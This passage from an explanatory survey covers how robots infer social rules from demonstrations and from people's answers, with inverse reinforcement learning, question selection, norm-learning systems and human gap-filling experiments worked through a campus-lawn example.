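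*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the behavior of noisily rational people in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward, up to an added constant. The people must share one reward, but they may differ in their surroundings or in how much they discount the future. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. The test combines the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into a matrix with two columns for each state. The reward is determined, up to a constant, exactly when the rank of the matrix (the number of independent columns) is one less than its number of columns.

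Collecting demonstrations takes a lot of effort, so it matters which environments an engineer picks. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that chooses them. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

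The tests used sets of 100 random mazes and simulated experts. A version of the algorithm that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotating through the mazes did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach. In the campus example, this would be like watching people stroll around while the library is closed. If they still avoid the lawn, they must have some reason other than their route.

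The advantage depends on how the environments differ. Choosing among them made no difference when they all revealed the same information. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error may remain, however many demonstrations the learner sees, if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that no available environment reveals.

When an engineer can't collect demonstrations elsewhere, the learner has to resolve the uncertainty another way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a convention, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages over a bounded set of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Averaging is a reasonable compromise between optimism and pessimism, but it blurs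 the distinction between rules and dislikes. For example, averaging a 6-minute penalty for a dislike with a 100-minute penalty representing a ban gives 53 minutes, which is too high for the dislike and too low for the ban.

All this work aims to infer a reward that predicts what people will do in new surroundings. If it succeeds, the learner may find that crossing the lawn lowers walkers' reward by 6 points, but not whether the reduction comes from wet shoes or from a rule that people take lightly. It also can't represent a ban that nobody breaks, since that would require an infinite penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper keeps rules separate from rewards, but its learner is given the rules and infers only the reward.

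### A lawn that opens on Sundays

Many rules depend on context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the safe distance to other cars depends on the weather, speed and traffic. Variation can therefore cause errors as well as provide evidence. If someone obedient crosses a lawn, crossing must be permitted in that situation, but it may be forbidden in others, so the learner has to work out which features of the situation matter.

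Suppose the lawn is open on Sundays and closed on other days, and 20 people walk to the library each day. In one week, 14 people cross the lawn on Sunday and nobody crosses on the other days. A learner that ignores the day sees 14 crossings in 140 walks and infers that crossing is permitted but that people dislike it as much as about 3 extra minutes of walking. When the gravel path closes on a Tuesday, the learner counts the lawn as 5 minutes (2 of walking plus 3 for the dislike) and the road as 6, so it crosses the lawn and breaks the rule.

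A learner that records the day of each walk can do much better. The week's walks are about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as probable if the lawn is open only on Sundays than if people feel the same mild dislike every day. Even a learner that began by treating all 128 possible sets of open days as equally likely would find the right one.

It is harder to tell whether the day itself matters. If Sunday was also the only dry day that week, a rule that allows walking on the lawn only in dry weather fits equally well. So does a rule that allows it only when there are no lectures. Watching another thousand walkers in the same week wouldn't distinguish between these rules. The learner needs to see a wet Sunday, a dry Monday or a weekday in the vacation, unless it can ask someone about each of these cases.

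Rolland and colleagues show that when the state includes something people's actions can't influence, such as the weather or the day of the week, no number of experts determines the reward up to a constant. Walkers might enjoy Sundays more than Mondays, for instance, and no choice of route would reveal it. This particular gap is harmless, because a preference for one day adds the same amount to every route on that day. The learner can still compare the lawn with the gravel on each day.

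That comparison doesn't show why people avoid the grass on weekdays. Perhaps the lawn is always open, but weekday visitors dislike walking on grass as much as 6 extra minutes of walking, while Sunday visitors don't mind it. The 120 weekday walks favor a weekday ban over this explanation by only 2.2 to 1.

Following one person across both days is more informative. Suppose a student crosses the grass on Sunday to save an ordinary minute. This is 113 times as likely if she doesn't mind the grass as if she dislikes it as much as losing 6 minutes. On Tuesday she is late for an exam, each minute matters ten times as much, and she takes the gravel. If she were free to cross and felt the same about the grass as on Sunday, she would take the gravel about once in 22,000 walks. Her shoes may have been better on Tuesday, or the grass wetter. If the camera footage rules out both, something else must have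 changed between the two days, such as a rule, a locked gate or the presence of a gardener who shouts at people and doesn't work on Sundays.

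## Asking, and being told, what is allowed

A robot that has watched people avoid a lawn can also ask one of them whether crossing is allowed. The answer is about the rule, so the robot doesn't need to know how much the person dislikes wet grass or how rushed they are. But people make mistakes and can't list every case in advance, so the robot still has to decide how far to trust an answer and what to conclude about actions nobody mentioned.

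### What one answer is worth

Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely explanations for the empty lawn: crossing is forbidden, crossing is permitted but people dislike it as much as walking for 6 extra minutes, or crossing is permitted and nobody minds it. Twenty walks that avoid the lawn practically eliminate the third explanation, but leave a 53 percent probability that crossing is forbidden and a 47 percent probability that people just dislike it.

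The robot then asks a passerby, "Is it allowed?", and she says no. If people get this question wrong 5 percent of the time, a "no" is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under a ban as without one, and the probability of a ban rises to 96 percent. Watching another 20 people avoid the lawn would have raised it to only 56 percent. The robot would have to watch about 460 more walks to get as much evidence as this answer provides, which would take 23 days at 20 people a day.

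If she says yes, the probability of a ban falls to 6 percent. If crossing would save the robot 1 minute and it counts breaking a ban as a loss of 60 minutes, its limit is 1.7 percent, so 6 percent is too high. A second, independent "yes" would reduce the probability to 0.3 percent. With the gravel path closed, the limit is about 7 percent, so one "yes" is enough.

These figures assume that the people who answer usually know the rule, but many may only have noticed that nobody crosses. If half of all walkers don't know the rule and say no to be safe, a "no" raises the probability of a ban to only 68 percent. A "yes" is as informative as before, because only people who think they know the rule say it. Asking a walker how she knows therefore helps. Her answer is new evidence if she has read the regulations, but if she inferred it from the empty lawn, it only repeats what the camera recorded.

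### Choosing a question

Asking whether the lawn is allowed isn't always the most informative question. If p is the probability that the answer will be yes, the uncertainty about the answer is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information a robot can expect from a question is this uncertainty minus whatever would remain if it already knew the truth. For people who are wrong 5 percent of the time, the remainder is 0.29 bits. The robot should therefore look for a question whose answer is hard to predict because the explanations disagree about it.

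The table adds a fourth explanation, that the gravel path is required. It gives the correct answer to each question under each explanation. It also gives the expected information from each question, both before the robot has seen anyone and after it has seen 20 people take the gravel. If there is a rule, walkers are as likely to mind walking on the grass as not.

| Question | Gravel required | Only the lawn forbidden | Permitted but disliked | Permitted and nobody minds | Bits before any walks | Bits after 20 walks |
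|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the lawn? | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Must I take the gravel? | Yes | No | No | No | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| If crossing were allowed, would you mind it? | Either | Either | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Asking whether you may cross the lawn distinguishes rules from tastes, but it can't distinguish a duty to take the gravel from a ban on the lawn alone, because the answer is no in both cases. Asking "Must I take the gravel?" distinguishes the duty from the ban. If crossing is permitted, asking "Would you mind?" distinguishes the two remaining explanations.

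After the 20 walks, the best question becomes the one about the gravel. The walks make some kind of rule more likely, so the robot can already guess that the answer about the lawn will be no. Asking about taste can also provide indirect evidence of a rule. If a walker who keeps off the grass says she wouldn't mind crossing it, her answer favors a rule over a shared dislike by 10 to 1.

### Questions that could change a plan

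The most informative question may not be the most useful one. If a robot is already on the gravel, learning that the gravel is required doesn't help it today, but learning that it is allowed to cross the lawn would save it a minute.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study a household robot that must decide which side effects to ask about. The user has told it that it may change some things and must not change others. It treats everything else as off limits until the user gives permission. Asking about every remaining item would be tedious for the user, who also may not think to list them all in advance.

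In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and possibly moving a box. The robot finds out which questions matter by planning repeatedly:

1. It plans as if the user allowed everything. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
2. It plans again as if the carpet were off limits, and adds whatever the new plan would change.
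3. It continues with other combinations of these items until no new ones appear.

The robot ends up with four items worth asking about: the carpet, one door and two boxes. It never asks about a third box or another closed door, because it would have no reason to touch them whatever the answers were. For the same reason, it would never ask about the boathouse detour on the campus.

If the user will answer only one question, the robot picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the robot's best acceptable plan after it asks about the items in Q, when C is the set of everything the user would allow. The worst-case regret of Q is the largest value of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) over every possible C and every other question Q′ about the same number of items.

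Suppose the gravel path is closed. The road takes 6 minutes and is certainly allowed, the lawn takes 2, and a route through a courtyard takes 3. If the robot asks about the lawn, the worst case is that only the courtyard is open, so the robot takes the road and loses 3 minutes. If it asks about the courtyard, the worst case is that only the lawn is open, and it loses 4. It should therefore ask about the lawn.

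This method ignores how likely each answer is, which is reasonable when the robot has no idea how likely they are. But suppose the robot has watched 20 people avoid the lawn and thinks there is a 47 percent chance that crossing it is allowed, while the courtyard is 90 percent likely to be open. Asking about the lawn would then save an average of 1.9 minutes, and asking about the courtyard would save 2.7.

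Sometimes the robot doesn't know whether any of its plans is acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the order of questions that will find an acceptable plan, or prove that there is none, with the fewest questions on average. In one example, the robot has two possible plans. Both require the same change, which has a 50 percent chance of being allowed, and each also requires a change of its own, which has a 60 percent chance. If the robot asks about the shared change first, it asks 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both plans. If it starts with one of the others because a "yes" is more likely, it asks 2.24.

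### Robots that ask and robots that listen

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a talking robot, to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. The robot had six actions, including talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet and walking. Its software can record whether each action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in each kind of place, but in the experiment it asked only about permission. It asked at most three randomly chosen questions per place, because the researchers thought that more questions would annoy people. An experimenter typed the answers, and three questions took about 10 seconds.

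Pepper stores what it learns as an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end is the evidence that the action is permitted, and the upper end is 1 minus the evidence that it isn't. A first "yes" gives [1, 1] and a first "no" gives [0, 0]. The experimenter said talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, so the interval became [0, 0.5], which is still closer to the first answer than to the second.

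By the end, Pepper had intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and kind of place. It was completely certain about 18 and had received conflicting answers about the other six. Those six took at least two questions each, and Pepper could ask at most 30, so each of the 18 must rest on a single answer. Whenever Pepper asked about the same action in both places of a kind, the answers conflicted. A robot that treated one answer as 95 percent reliable would have avoided this overconfidence, but it would also need to consider that two libraries can have different rules.

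Learning that people are permitted to be quiet in a library doesn't show whether they have to be. But an action is obligatory if every alternative is forbidden, so Pepper could have found out by asking whether people are permitted to talk loudly and whether they are permitted to talk quietly.

Other systems learn from what people tell them. The system in Olson and Forbus (2022), *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, extracts rules from simple English sentences. It interprets "must", "should" and plain commands as obligations, and "must not", "cannot" and "do not" as prohibitions. It interprets "you may" and "you can" as meaning that an action is optional, because someone giving instructions would have said "must" if the action were required. In a question such as "Can I eat here?", "can" covers both obligatory and optional actions, because the person asking only wants to know whether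 eating is forbidden.

Such sentences can be more specific than behavior. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting. This suggests that throwing shells there is either obligatory or optional, but doesn't favor either. If a waiter said "You may throw them on the floor", the child would know that it was optional.

The system records how common an action is separately from whether it is allowed, so it can learn both "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal" without a contradiction. In a test, it recognized all 100 sentences that expressed a norm or a frequency, but mistakenly identified 4 of 135 other sentences as expressing one. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers had written or simplified the sentences, so ordinary conversation would be harder.

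A single remark can also contain several facts. If a cleaning robot picks up a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that the ownership is the reason. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that uses all three. It can learn a general rule from direct instruction or infer one from examples of what it may and may not do with particular objects. It assumes natural liberty, meaning that it may do whatever no rule forbids.

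In simulations with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules, the researchers told the system whether it could perform each action on some of the blocks. When they did this for half the blocks and the system knew who owned each one, its learned rules classified 94.5 percent of actions correctly. With a quarter of the blocks, the rules classified 79 percent correctly, compared with 58 percent for assuming that everything was allowed. With so few examples, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones. A person could correct this by stating the rule directly.

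Examples can also correct stated rules. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it. Tan and colleagues' system therefore narrows a rule if it conflicts with examples of permitted actions. If a gardener told the system to keep off the lawn but had earlier let it fetch a ball from the grass, it would look for a condition that distinguished when it was allowed on the lawn from when it wasn't. If the gardener had only been making an exception that day, the system could narrow the rule too much.

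### Cases that nobody mentioned

A robot will meet actions that no answer covered, however many questions it asks. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people fill such gaps according to the kind of rules they have learned. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, meaning that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, while people who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, meaning that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. In one experiment, participants read about a farm where mice had to follow two rules. When the rules forbade mice to enter the red and yellow barns, participants concluded that mice could enter the green one. When the rules permitted mice to enter the red and yellow barns, participants concluded that the green one was off limits.

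People who learned one rule of each kind still tended toward natural liberty, but less when the unmentioned action could cause harm. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies, where people constantly meet new situations and benefit from exploring them. The effect of possible harm also seems sensible, since exploring is less attractive when someone else could get hurt.

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 120 adults and 103 children aged 4 to 6, and added a version in which mice had to visit the red and yellow barns. Adults rated the status of visiting the green barn from 1 to 6. Children said whether it was okay for a mouse to go in and whether the mouse had to.

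| Rules learned | Adults: permissible | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 |

Adults and children drew opposite conclusions from the obligations. Adults leaned toward thinking that a mouse could visit the green barn once it had done its duty, whereas most children thought that it couldn't. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce norms strictly and tend to confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. They add that American adults may value personal freedom unusually highly, so adults elsewhere could answer differently.

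The averages make the difference look clearer than it is. The adults' average rating of 4.02 for "permissible" was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, although their average rating for "forbidden" was significantly below it. Their ratings for "permissible" also varied almost as much as the scale allows, so many adults probably gave the same answer as the children.

Neither group tended to infer that a mouse had to visit the green barn, whatever the rules. A robot that fills gaps in the rules as these people do would therefore have to learn its obligations another way.

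*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports similar experiments with 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages. It found that children who learned prohibitions were reluctant to permit anything else until about age 5, so the adult habit of inferring natural liberty from prohibitions seems to develop with age.

Obligations are harder to interpret than prohibitions or permissions because their effect on other actions depends on whether the agent can do those actions too. A mouse can visit three barns in a day, so a duty to visit two of them leaves it free to visit the third. But a duty to take the gravel rules out the lawn because it can't take both.

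### Teachers and passersby

These inferences make sense if the teacher knows all the rules and chooses the most informative ones to mention. Suppose instead that a teacher picks two of the forbidden barns at random and names them. If only the red and yellow barns are forbidden, she is certain to name those two. If the green barn is forbidden too, there are three possible pairs, and she names red and yellow only a third of the time. She is therefore three times as likely to name red and yellow if the green barn is open. A teacher trying to be helpful would provide stronger evidence, because if three of the four barns were forbidden, she could simply say that only the blue one is open.

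Demonstrations can work the same way if someone chooses them to teach. Suppose a gardener shows a new robot two routes to the library, the gravel and the road. If the lawn were also permitted and the gardener picked two of the three routes at random, the chance of leaving out the lawn would be one in three. If the lawn were banned, the gardener would be certain to leave it out, so the tour favors a ban by 3 to 1. Seeing two ordinary walkers avoid the lawn favors a ban over a 6-minute dislike by only 1.01 to 1. The walkers chose their routes to reach the library, and may not have known that a robot was learning from them.

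A robot that treats ordinary recordings as lessons will draw conclusions that nobody intended, and those conclusions will depend on which recordings the engineer collected. If it takes each recorded walk as a teacher's example of what is permitted, it will infer that everything else is forbidden (residual prohibition). Given only recordings of rebukes, it will take them as a list of prohibitions and infer that everything else is allowed.

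Even a good teacher's silence is informative only about actions she considered. For example, regulations written before electric scooters existed don't show that their author would have allowed scooters on the grass. The robot can ask about scooters if someone still has the authority to answer.

### Answers that mislead

People often shorten what they know when they pass it on, and a dislike can turn into a prohibition along the way. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about imaginary creatures called Glerks, who don't like eating purple berries because they find them icky. Each participant wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child about the island. Other participants each read one of these messages and wrote their own, and this was repeated for a total of four generations of about 90 people each.

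The messages increasingly gave an instruction without a reason, such as "Don't eat the purple berries". Agreement that the berries were forbidden rose by an average of 0.64 points per generation on a six-point scale, and agreement that Glerks would be punished for eating them rose by 0.52. People who received an instruction without a reason rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who received an instruction with a reason.

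Olson and Forbus's system would make the same mistake, because it interprets every "do not" as a prohibition. A robot that hears "Don't walk on the grass" should ask why. If the answer is that the grass is wet, the speaker may only have been giving advice.

But reasons can be unreliable too. In another experiment, Partington and colleagues began with the statement that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries. Over the generations, participants became more likely to think that the berries were unsafe, although there was no mention of danger in the original statement.

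Retelling also means that many answers can have a single source. If ten walkers say that crossing is forbidden but all heard it from the same gardener, their answers give the robot little more evidence than the gardener's alone. If two walkers with independent information disagree, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time, their answers cancel out and the probability of a ban returns to 53 percent, which leaves the robot unsure whether crossing is allowed.

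Olson and Forbus give an example of five answers about eating on a bus. The driver and a sign permit it, two friends say not to, and a stranger says people should eat. Their system gives every source equal weight, so it rates "optional" and "forbidden" as equally well supported, at about 0.47 each. This seems wrong, because a driver or a sign has authority over what passengers may do, while a friend may only be expressing an opinion about manners. Olson and Forbus suggest that future systems could weigh kinds of evidence differently.

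People also state rules they don't follow. Olson and Forbus point out that cheating is common even though most people consider it wrong, so they don't require people to obey a rule before it counts as a norm. Malle and colleagues do require this. If every walker says that crossing is forbidden but half of them cross, the ban can count as a norm under the first definition but not the second. The robot could then ask whether anyone would object if it crossed too. If nobody would, the ban may exist only in the college regulations, and the robot has to decide whether to obey them or cross as others do.
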